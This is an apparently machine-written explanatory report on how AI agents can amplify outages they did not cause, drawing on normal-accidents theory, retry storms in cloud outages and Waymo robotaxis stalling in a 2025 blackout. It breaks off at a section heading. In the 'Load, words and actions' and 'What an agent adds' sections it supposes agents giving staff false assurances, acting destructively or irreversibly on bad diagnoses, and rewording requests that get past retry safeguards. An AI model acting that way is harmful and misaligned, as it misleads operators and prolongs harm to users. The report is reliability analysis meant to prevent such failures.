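# When AI agents make an existing outage worse

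## How one failure makes another worse

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as writing and deploying code, handling customers' requests, driving cars or monitoring servers. Agents depend on other technical systems, which can break. A *fault* is something that has gone wrong in a technical system, such as a crashed server, a dead traffic signal or a rejected credential. An *outage* is a period when a service people depend on is down or badly degraded. Many faults never become outages, because large services keep spare machines that take over when one fails.

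An agent that runs into a fault always responds in some way, even if it only retries or stops. The response is usually harmless, but sometimes it makes the problem bigger or longer. Engineers have no settled name for this, so this report uses *coupled failure* to mean an outage or fault that an agent did not cause, combined with a response from the agent that increases the harm.

A case qualifies if the fault began independently of the agent, the agent responded to the fault, and the response added harm. Independence is usually easy to check by asking whether the fault would have happened with the agent switched off. A response can be a deliberate repair, but a delivery robot that stops in a doorway has also responded, as has a program that continues its task as though nothing were wrong. Added harm is harder to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened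 if the agent had done nothing, which nobody can observe. A timeline can often give a rough answer, for example by showing that the service was recovering until the agent acted, but it is rarely enough to measure the added harm.

Coupled failures differ from outages that an agent starts itself. If an agent deletes a healthy database, the obvious question is why its owners gave it the power to do so. In a coupled failure, the harmful behavior appears only when something else has broken, so the agent may behave well for months and pass every test that its developers run on working systems.

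The line between the two is not always clear. Suppose an agent wrote the code that later crashes, and another copy of the same agent botches the repair. Or suppose ordinary traffic from a company's agents uses up the spare capacity that would have absorbed the fault. In both cases it is doubtful that the fault was independent of the agents. An agent may also meet a trivial fault, such as a rejected password, and work around it so destructively that the workaround causes nearly all the harm. Such cases pass the test as written, since the fault came first and the agent was reacting to it, but they are borderline.

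### Normal accidents

The best-known account of how small failures combine, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), is much older than AI agents. Perrow, a sociologist, looked for the causes of accidents in the properties of systems. He thought the usual explanations, such as operator error, faulty equipment or poor training, did not go far enough.

His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, sets out the argument in steps. No system is perfect, and faults can arise in its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers therefore add safeguards, such as spare components, buffers and alarms that prompt operators to act. These cope well with one failure at a time. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and training did not cover. The interaction gets past the safeguards and confuses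 the operators, and if failures also spread quickly through the system, part or all of it fails.

Perrow called the two properties involved *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that the parts of a system can interact in ways that operators did not foresee and cannot readily see. It is high where parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into one another or can be observed only indirectly. Tight coupling means that parts affect each other quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. The steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and only one method works. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarizing the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, says that a tightly coupled process, once started, has to finish within a certain period.

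A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one part fails others follow, but everyone can understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties. Perrow argued that an accident in systems like these is "normal", meaning built into the system, even if rare. He thought society should abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign a technology if such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

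Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. He held that the operators would have easily handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. Pockets of steam in the cooling circuit pushed up the indicated water level while the core was losing water. Following their training, the operators cut back the emergency water injection, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow thought all of it might have melted if someone had not arrived about two hours in and seen what the people already in the room had missed.

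The reading was accurate, and the operators responded to it with a rule they had learned. But they misunderstood what state the plant was in, and its designers had never imagined that state. An AI agent that reads a dashboard during an outage can easily end up in the same position.

The theory also applies to safeguards. People usually respond to a failure by adding one, such as a backup or an automatic shutoff, but each addition is a new component that can fail and is connected to the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, which partly melted. An agent assigned to monitor and repair a service is also an addition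 of this kind.

### The high-reliability school

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, were struck by how seldom some organizations that do dangerous work had disasters. They wrote about aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organizations. They attributed the rarity of disasters to four features: leaders agree that safety is a goal alongside performance, a shared culture of reliability lets the organization be centralized and decentralized at once, people learn from accidents and near misses, and the organization has a great deal of redundancy.

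Two of these contradict Perrow directly. He saw redundancy as a source of new accidents. He also doubted that an organization could be centralized and decentralized at the same time, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where someone can see the whole system, while complexity requires people on the spot who can make sense of unusual combinations of small failures. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign.

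In work published in 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan systematically applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system. The high-reliability view came out worse, according to *Accidents, Normal*, though that is Perrow's own account and so hardly neutral. Sagan found that group interests within and among the military organizations had made training ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents, and that the lessons they did draw could be counterproductive. He later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

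Dulac and colleagues, writing as engineers, think that both schools went wrong. They object that the organizations the high-reliability researchers chose were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers reduced the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors with limited handoffs and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. If loosely coupled systems are safe, that supports Perrow's argument.

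They object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and generalized from its faults. Engineers can also make a system simpler by removing a hazard, loosening a connection, or installing an interlock that blocks a dangerous combination of steps. Engineers can limit the damage without foreseeing every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. This position seems more useful for software, where loosening a connection may take only a small change to the code or its settings.

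Dulac and colleagues also point out that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if the components interact unsafely. This corrects Perrow, who wrote about accidents that begin with failures. The correction matters for agents because an agent that repeats a failed request, or restarts a server that has stopped answering, may be doing what its developers intended.

### Postmortems, triggers and amplifiers

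Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists software failures among the dangers people were only beginning to recognize at the time. Much of the work of dealing with them now falls to *site reliability engineering* (SRE), a practice Google developed in the early 2000s for keeping large online services running and learning from their failures. Its engineers learn largely from *postmortems*, written accounts of an incident's timeline, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Postmortems customarily avoid blaming individuals, and Perrow gives a good reason for this: once investigators have blamed an operator, the operator is replaced or retrained and the rest of the system stays as it was.

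Postmortems have two weaknesses as evidence. The company that had the failure usually writes them, and Perrow warned about investigations by people with a stake in the result. He also noticed that investigators go only where an accident has happened. If they find conditions A and B there, they blame them without looking at the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Similarly, finding an agent at work during a bad outage does not establish that it made the outage worse.

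A careful postmortem separates the *trigger*, which starts a failure, from the *amplifier*, which makes it larger or longer. The separation is useful because complexity and coupling are standing conditions, whereas an accident is an event and needs another event to cause it. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis built around an aviation example, makes this point against Perrow's claim that complexity and coupling "inevitably will produce an accident". A fragile service can therefore run for months until something sets it off. Engineers who repair only the trigger leave the service vulnerable to the next trigger, which may look nothing like the last.

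### A pool alarm sent by email

The first example is an accident at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park in Brühl, near Cologne, in which two unrelated faults combined and no AI agent was involved. On Friday, November 13, 2026, the automatic dosing system put far too much chlorine into the hotel pool. *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault into a...* (Sharma, 2026), drawing on the public broadcaster WDR, reports that the pool's safety system detected the problem and sent an alarm by email. Microsoft's email services had been down since the day before, and the message never reached the staff. They found out when guests began to have trouble breathing.

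Around 40 emergency responders came to the hotel. They assessed 15 injured guests, most of whom had irritated airways, and took four to the hospital. Marschner (2026) writes in *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand* that some guests also complained of nausea, and that the dosing system reported abnormal chlorine levels only by email. The pool reopened after the hotel replaced the water.

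The link between the two faults rests on the account of the park's operator, reported in EconoTimes' *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt* (2026), and the operator has some interest in blaming Microsoft. There is no particular reason to doubt that the emails failed to arrive, but it is unclear how quickly anyone would have read them on a working day.

In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) blamed the email outage on a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle network traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. The defect made a server stop responding under increased load. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft had begun to roll out a fix for the gateways more than three months earlier. Microsoft traced the outage partly to that fix, which had caused no visible trouble in the meantime. On November 12, three ordinary conditions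 coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers would have handled all three at once without the defect.

As servers dropped out, the service automatically redistributed traffic. This is normally a safeguard, but here extra load made gateways hang, so moving traffic to the surviving ones would have tended to bring them down too. More than 80 percent of the gateway servers stopped responding. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, lists a failed containment system among the causes, along with the dormant bug and the reduced capacity. The outage is close to a textbook case of Perrow's point about safety devices. Microsoft described it as unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents".

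The hotel pool's dosing system and Outlook failed independently, but the Outlook outage blocked the email warning about the dosing fault. For the guests, the dosing fault was the trigger and the lost warning was the amplifier, because it let people go on using the pool until they felt ill. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned*, presents the outage as the trigger, although Wilkins notes in the article that no Microsoft service controlled the dosing.

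If an alarm sends a message only when something is wrong, staff receive no message both when all is well and when the channel has failed. The hotel's staff may well have known that Outlook was down, but to act on that, someone would also have had to remember that the pool's alarm depended on it. Perrow had this sort of connection in mind when he wrote about interactions that operators cannot readily see.

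In another respect, the accident fits Perrow's theory badly, because it was so easy to prevent. Stephan Skrobisch, a cybersecurity architect whom WDR interviewed, mentioned an audible alarm as another way to alert the staff, and a siren by the pool would work without a mail server. Perrow distrusted redundant devices like this, but it is hard to see what new accident a siren could cause. Dulac and colleagues would probably count this as another case in which a modest design change is enough to prevent an accident.

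### Load, words and actions

The hotel accident does not pass the test for a coupled failure, because no agent responded to anything. If the hotel had put an agent in charge of the pool, the agent might have done better than the email alarm, for instance by phoning the front desk when the message bounced. It might also have made matters worse, in the same ways that agents can amplify outages in general.

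One way is by adding load. An agent that learns that its warning did not go through will probably send it again. A single agent doing this makes no difference to Microsoft, but if the agents of thousands of customers do it at the same moment, they add traffic to servers that are already failing under traffic and can keep them down. Engineers call this a retry storm. An agent may also try to get around the fault by using another account or service, which spreads the extra load to systems that were still healthy. Each agent's behavior is sensible on its own, but harm results because there are so many agents and everything that shares the service is tightly coupled.

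An agent can make an outage worse without touching a machine, by giving people false information that they then act on. It might tell a receptionist that the pool had passed its checks when it had no current reading, and the receptionist would let guests in. Or it might tell a technician that the sensor was broken and the water was fine, and the technician would replace a good sensor while the chlorine stayed in the water. The operators at Three Mile Island went wrong in a similar way, although their instruments were giving them correct readings. A customer who believes a false statement may lose an afternoon, but an engineer who believes it may repair the wrong thing while the outage goes on.

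An agent that controls the dosing system could also change the dose based on an old measurement, or restart the controller and wipe the settings a technician would need to find the fault. In SRE, a step meant to end or limit an incident is called *remediation*, and common kinds are restarts, rollbacks and configuration changes. Any of them can do harm if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. An agent with the right permissions can act on its own bad diagnosis within seconds, whereas a person who hears bad advice has at least a moment to doubt it. Some actions, such as deleting data, may be impossible to undo.

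One failure can also make another worse. An agent that mistakes a slow database for a crashed one may report a crash to the engineers on duty and then restart the database. The restart cuts off every program that was still connected, and they all try to reconnect at once.

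## Retries that keep a recovering service down

Retry storms are older than AI agents, because ordinary software also repeats failed requests. Two large cloud outages in 2025 continued for hours after engineers had fixed the initial problems, and agents had no reported role in either.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud's Service Control system checks customers' requests against their quotas and policies. Google had released new code for it region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so it never ran during the gradual release. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered Spanner, the database that Service Control reads, and Spanner copied it around the world within seconds. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, quotes Google's explanation that the new code had no error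 handling, so it crashed on the blank fields, and Service Control kept restarting and crashing in every region.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out a kill switch within 40, according to the part of Google's report reposted by the software company Ventrata. Smaller regions began to recover first. In some larger ones, including us-central1 in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same Spanner table and overloaded it, which Google called a "herd effect". Cyber Security News, drawing on the same report, adds that Service Control had no randomized exponential backoff, meaning that its copies did not wait a random, increasing time between retries.

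TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), another customer notice, gives Google's preliminary times. The incident began at 10:49, every region except Iowa had recovered by 12:48, and Iowa followed at 13:49. The kill switch was in place by about 11:30, so most of the outage came after the fix. The overload in Iowa cannot explain all of that time, since other regions also needed more than an hour. Iowa's additional hour is a rough estimate of the delay the overload caused. BTW Media reports that Google's public status page also depended on the failing systems, which delayed the first notice by about an hour.

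### AWS, October 2025

The effects of the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on October 19 and 20 lasted longer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program draws up plans that list the current addresses, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. One copy fell unusually far behind and wrote an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, cleaning up after applying the newest plan, deleted the old plan as out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the Northern Virginia region. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers repaired it by hand.

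The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and were back by 2:25 a.m. Several things prolonged the event, which AWS says ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a "lease" on each of its physical servers and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs the DynamoDB database. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and every timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the software was fully busy but made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected management servers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were in place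 by 5:28.

New virtual machines could then start, but because of a backlog of network settings, many started without a working connection. Clearing the backlog took until 10:36. Meanwhile, the health checks for AWS's network load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, were testing new machines before their settings had arrived. Healthy equipment alternately failed and passed these checks, so the load balancers kept removing it and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, which triggered an automatic failover that took more healthy capacity out of service. Connection errors stopped when engineers turned off the automatic failover at 9:36.

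AWS's report includes a smaller example that looks even more like a botched repair. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. New machines were unavailable, so the replacements stalled halfway and left customers' clusters unusable. Operators finished restoring the clusters at 4:05 a.m. the next day.

A software defect triggered each outage, and safeguards and recovery procedures did much to make it worse. At Google, restarting many copies of a program at once overloaded the database, while at AWS, selective restarts combined with a limit on new work cleared the congestion. Whether a restart helps depends on what the program does in its first minute after restarting, which an engineer or agent cannot tell just from seeing that it is stuck.

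### How a failure sustains itself

Each failed lease renewal in EC2 caused the next one. This is an example of a *metastable failure*, which continues after its original trigger has gone. The backlog of network settings was different because it consisted of useful work and shrank as the software processed it.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), by Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, gives a simple example. A server that can handle 10 requests a second on average is keeping up with clients that send 9.5. If a client waits nine seconds without an answer, it sends the request again, up to three times. Then, for 200 seconds, clients send 20 requests a second.

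Once the queue reaches about 90 requests, a new request waits more than nine seconds, so its client times out and sends a copy before the server gets to the original. The server still processes the original, which is wasted work because the client has stopped waiting for it. The copy joins the queue and delays other requests until they time out and produce copies too. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after traffic had returned to normal.

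Without retries, a simple queue with arrivals below capacity always drains eventually. With retries, the same server under the same load can settle into either a short queue or a long one, and whichever it settles into tends to persist. An engineer who looks only at how many customers are arriving will see nothing wrong. When Alvaro and colleagues cut new requests to eight a second, the simulated server recovered quickly. This remedy is awkward because it turns away customers the server could normally handle, but AWS did much the same when it limited incoming work.

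### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability *p* and that a client retries up to *n* times. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of attempts per request is

A = 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)

With three retries, A is about 1.42 when 30 percent of attempts fail and 1.88 when half do. Large services are chains in which one program calls another, which calls a third. If each of *d* tiers retries this way, the load on the last tier can reach A^d. With three tiers, that is 2.85 times the normal load when 30 percent of attempts fail and 6.59 times when half do.

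A modest failure rate can overload a server. If a server can handle 35 requests per unit of time and normally receives 30, it has about a sixth more capacity than it needs. With three retries, the load passes 35 once about 14 percent of attempts fail, since 30 × (1 + 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.003) is about 34.9. The queue then lengthens, more requests time out, and *p* rises. The formula omits this feedback because it treats *p* as fixed.

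The multi-tier figures are upper limits. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026), which presents the formula, also simulates a chain of five services in three failure scenarios. For the worst scenario, the formula gave a load of up to 10.3 times normal, but the simulated load was only 1.34 times normal. Real queues reject work when they fill up, which limits the multiplication, and waiting between attempts spreads them out.

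Even so, retries lowered the share of requests that succeeded. In the worst scenario, where three of the five services failed 60 percent of requests, the share fell from 55.4 percent without retries to 41.5 percent with them. Retries took places in the queue from new requests and used up processing time on attempts that mostly failed again. These results come from one simulated design, so the exact percentages do not mean much. But retries lowered the success rate in all three scenarios, which contradicts the usual assumption that a retry can at worst be useless.

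### Is overload the cause?

The standard explanation, which this section has followed so far, is that a surge causes retries, which cause a lasting overload. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) think this confuses a symptom with the cause, as they explain in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. Their model of a retry storm uses the same server as above, with a capacity of 35 and a load of 30, and clients that resend every unanswered request after four time steps.

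The extra load from retries is harmful largely because the server handles requests in the wrong order. Clients send 30 new requests per step, and the server can process 35. If it processed only requests it had not yet answered, it would reduce the backlog of those requests by five per step, no matter how many copies were also waiting. Instead, it works through the queue in order of arrival and uses much of its capacity to answer copies of requests it has already answered.

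Farahbakhsh and colleagues generalize this to a *metastable fault*, their term for a cycle of components that each behave sensibly alone but disturb one another when connected. The client resends requests to get an answer, which lengthens the server's queue. To shorten the queue, the server processes whatever comes next, leaving the client's newer requests unanswered. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle, though a cycle can exist without causing a failure if the components schedule their work well. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that accidents can happen when every component works as designed.

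They prefer to have the server keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, instead of turning customers away. They also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating, which does not fit a theory about overload. AWS's health checks alternated between pass and fail in a somewhat similar way, but the delayed network settings were a continuing outside cause.

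The two accounts disagree less than they first appear to, because the standard account already allowed for lost capacity as well as added load, and removing load does end many of these failures. The new account is more useful for finding remedies that don't turn customers away. One such remedy, serving original requests before retries, works only if the server can recognize a retry, which is harder when the client is an agent.

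### Agents as clients

Most AI agents call a model that runs on another company's servers, and a single task can take many calls. When the model service fails, the agent's software retries the call, as any other client would. Many companies route these calls through a gateway that sends them to a second provider if the first one is down.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested such a gateway, mainly to see whether a conversation survives the switch to a second model. They work for Metriqual, which makes a gateway of this kind. When their gateway forwarded the full history, the second model recalled a fact from the start of the conversation in 744 of 750 cases. When it forwarded only the latest message, the second model never recalled the fact, although it always returned an answer. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since a chat request normally includes the history and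 many gateways pass on the whole request.

The retry storm happened by accident during testing. The testers had chosen Google's Gemini as the fallback, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute, and 100 conversations switched to it at once. Gemini accepted a few requests and rejected the rest. Each rejected client waited exactly two seconds and tried again. At that rate, 100 clients send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit, so the limit never reset. Eventually the gateway ran out of network connections and crashed, and all 100 conversations failed.

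Pandey and Singh write that longer, randomized waits solved the problem. Longer waits do stop clients from flooding the service with retries, but they don't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need more than six minutes, but their clients gave up after five attempts, which takes well under a minute with the waits they used. All 750 cases in the main test used Anthropic's Claude as the fallback instead of Gemini.

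A companion paper, *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), lists the retry storm as one of five ways this kind of infrastructure fails. It describes a mock provider and retries at one-second intervals, with a quarter of requests failing permanently after a momentary error. The two accounts differ in some details, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number. *FailureAtlas* adds that a provider may charge for a partly finished response, so each wave of retries can cost money without producing anything.

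A failure can also outlast its trigger without any extra load. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, counts the requests in progress to enforce a limit. When a provider timed out, LiteLLM sometimes failed to subtract the request from the count. After enough of these errors, the count reached the limit and LiteLLM rejected every new request, even though none were in progress. A user reported having to reset the counter by hand.

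*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, November 2026) has the best measurements. Zhang and Wang overloaded vLLM, a common program for serving language models, on a single high-end GPU. New calls arrived at 60 percent of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times. Zhang and Wang then observed the system for 12 minutes after the burst.

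Without retries, all three models tested recovered within those 12 minutes. With retries, none did, and clients received no answer to any call that arrived after the burst. Once every attempt is timing out, making four attempts per call raises a load of 60 percent to 240 percent. After a smaller burst, at 1.5 times capacity, all three models recovered despite the retries, apparently because the backlog was well short of the two-minute deadline.

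Zhang and Wang found that cancelling the server's work as soon as a client gave up helped but was not enough, as clients received answers to only 13 to 38 percent of the later calls. On the model they traced in detail, a retry joined the back of a queue about two minutes long, so the server typically started on it less than half a second before the retry's deadline. The server then cancelled it and started on another call that was also about to expire. Between 79 and 85 percent of the prompt text the server processed belonged to calls it later cancelled. The server's counter of processed text missed a third to half of the work, so a person or agent relying on it would have underestimated how busy the server was.

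A cap on retries also restored service by refusing most of them, but about half of the calls from the burst never got an answer. Connecting each retry to the work already under way for the same call, which engineers call *coalescing*, restored service and answered every call, though some answers were late. A limited queue worked when it served the newest calls first, but a queue of the same size did not work when it served them in order of arrival. This result, from a real server, supports the claim that scheduling matters as well as load.

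### What an agent adds to ordinary retries

In all three of these studies, the clients were scripts that retried the same request under a fixed policy. *FailureAtlas* calls its clients "agents", but no model decided whether to try again. The experiments therefore measure what the software underneath an agent does. The added effect of the agent's own decisions has mostly been argued rather than measured. A later section covers experiments on what agents do when their tools fail, but those don't measure the load this behavior puts on a struggling service.

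An agent that gets no answer may reword its request, as a person might, and the server will treat the reworded request as new. Zhang and Wang's setup merged duplicate requests only when they had the same call identifier and identical settings, and a reworded request would normally have a new identifier. A cap on retries would not count it, and a server that prioritizes original requests over retries would give it priority. Slight rewording could therefore bypass most of the protections engineers have built against retries.

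Agents can also add tiers to the chain. OpenAI's standard Python library, for example, retries up to twice by default, for a total of three attempts. If an agent tries a failing tool three times and the tool uses that library, one step becomes nine attempts. If the agent then starts four sub-agents to look for another way, and each does the same, they add 36 more. These totals are simple multiplication, not a forecast, for the same reason that the formula for several tiers overshot in simulation. But they show how reasonable settings at each level can produce an excessive number of attempts that no one intended.

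An agent that switches to another tool moves the load elsewhere, which can overload systems that were still working. This has already happened with ordinary software. In October 2026, a power failure shut down one of the three zones in Google's London region, and Google Cloud (2026) reported that redirected work then saturated the other two, causing errors for customers who had nothing in the failed zone. An agent may find alternatives that a failover system would not, and the owners of those alternatives will have had less reason to plan for the traffic. An agent can also ask people for help, which adds to their load, as Waymo's robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout described in the next section.

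Production evidence is clearer for retries than for agents. Zhang and Wang cite a 2022 survey that found retries sustained more than half of 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least one large provider, Amazon Bedrock, which serves models to other companies, also regards retries as a practical threat. Zhang and Wang cite its engineers, who stop accepting requests for an overfull queue partly to prevent retries from adding to it.

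Attributing a particular outage to agents is harder. On February 27, 2026, customers of Google's Gemini models received overload errors for about two hours. A configuration change to a safety filter triggered the outage, which also affected Google's customer-service agents and its tools for building them. Google Cloud's account says the filter lost capacity and engineers added more, but it gives no figure for retries and does not separate agents from other clients. AWS's report on the October 2025 outage does not separate them either. In cases like these, agents could have added a great deal to the load or almost nothing. To find out, a provider would have to label agents' traffic and count how many requests belonged to the same task.

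### Backoff, jitter, budgets and circuit breakers

Engineers have four standard defenses. *Exponential backoff* makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to a maximum. Each client then sends fewer requests per minute as an outage goes on, which gives a rate limit time to reset. Backoff doesn't reduce the number of clients, and clients that failed at the same moment will also retry at the same moment.

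*Jitter* adds a random amount to each wait so that clients spread out. It takes about one line of code, but Mehan and Saluja searched 200 popular Python projects and found it in only one of 113 retry configurations. The configurations came from just 23 projects, and the search missed many others. The amount of randomness also matters. *ContinuityBench* added at most one second per wait, so 100 clients that failed together would still return within about a second of one another the first time, even if they drifted apart later.

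Exponential backoff and jitter don't limit the total number of attempts. In Mehan and Saluja's simulation, a retry policy that used both did worse than no retries. The clients in Zhang and Wang's experiments also waited a random time before retrying, though only up to three seconds, and the server still collapsed. Backoff and jitter protect well against a brief fault or a synchronized wave of retries, but they mostly postpone the load when a service is short of capacity for several minutes.

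A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries. Google's engineering guidance allows retries only up to a fixed share of first attempts, and Zhang and Wang used 10 percent. Nearly every failed request can be retried when failures are few, but the budget runs out when most requests fail, which keeps the extra load small. Some requests therefore never succeed, as with the calls from the burst in Zhang and Wang's experiment. That may be acceptable for a web page that a person can reload, but it is worse for an agent that cannot finish a long task without the missing answer and may start the whole task again.

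A *circuit breaker* stops sending requests to a service once too many have failed, and tries again after a pause. In Mehan and Saluja's simulation, a breaker that opened at a 50 percent failure rate kept the load close to normal, and about as many requests succeeded as with no retries. A breaker is also simple, but it is either open or closed, and can switch back and forth as a service partly recovers. It also depends on detecting failures accurately. AWS's automatic failover was not a circuit breaker but worked on the same principle, and it cut off healthy machines because the health checks were wrong. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

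When an open breaker returns an error, ordinary software reports it and stops, but an agent may try something else, which the breaker can't control. The defenses would work better if they applied to the whole task rather than to each request. An agent could attach one identifier to every request it sends for a task, including reworded requests and those from sub-agents, and count them all against a single budget. Part of this already exists. Zhang and Wang describe a request coordinator in the open-source project llm-d that can match a resubmitted request to the original by its identifier, even if the text has changed. However, the services an agent turns to as alternatives would have to honor the same identifier, and they often belong to other companies.

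## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Agents can overload people with requests for help, much as they overload machines with retries. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in the street to wait for an answer from remote staff.

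The blackout meets the test for a coupled failure more clearly than most cases. The fire would have happened even if every robotaxi had been parked, the cars responded to the dark signals by stopping, and an ambulance arrived late because one of them was in its way. The cars' contribution to the disruption across the city is much harder to estimate.

### From the first dark signals to the suspension

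The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). About 130,000 customers lost power. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) wrote that it had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours.

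The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Firefighters had to move the car to let other units in. Waymo blames the day's stoppages on a surge of requests to its remote staff, but that surge began more than two hours later, so something else must have stopped this car.

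At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. An hour later its press office told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the cars were still serving the city. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual level, and the staff took longer to answer them.

The two best-documented incidents began within the next hour. At 5:14 dispatchers sent an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28, then again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. SFMTA puts the delay at 40 minutes. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked a later one. A dispatcher trying to get the car moved was still on hold at 5:53.

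By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had taken over some of the dispatchers' work. At 5:46 he texted the location of the blocked fire truck to Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, one of five messages he sent in three hours. The *Chronicle* obtained their messages, and Mass Transit carried its story as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana wrote that the locations Lurie had sent were clear and that her teams were still finding new ones. Service resumed on Sunday, except in areas without power. Transport Topics (2025) reports that 21,000 customers still had no electricity that day.

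### Many cars with the same question

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The car then waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. On December 20, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that the backlog left some cars standing at intersections.

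About 70 remote employees handled requests from about 3,000 Waymo cars across the country as of March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose drivers compete with Waymo for passengers, pointed out that Waymo has not published how many requests its remote employees received during the blackout, how long the cars waited, or how many cars stalled at intersections.

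Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had interrupted cellular service and cut the cars off from remote staff, Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also considered this, as well as the possibility that the cars had rejected the advice they received. He also suggested that robotaxi companies might be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Waymo's account confirms that there was a backlog but leaves open how well the company managed it.

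Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer a car that is stuck behind another stuck car, neither moves, so the order in which they answer cars matters as well as how many they answer. The overloaded servers in the previous section had a similar problem.

### A hypothetical queue

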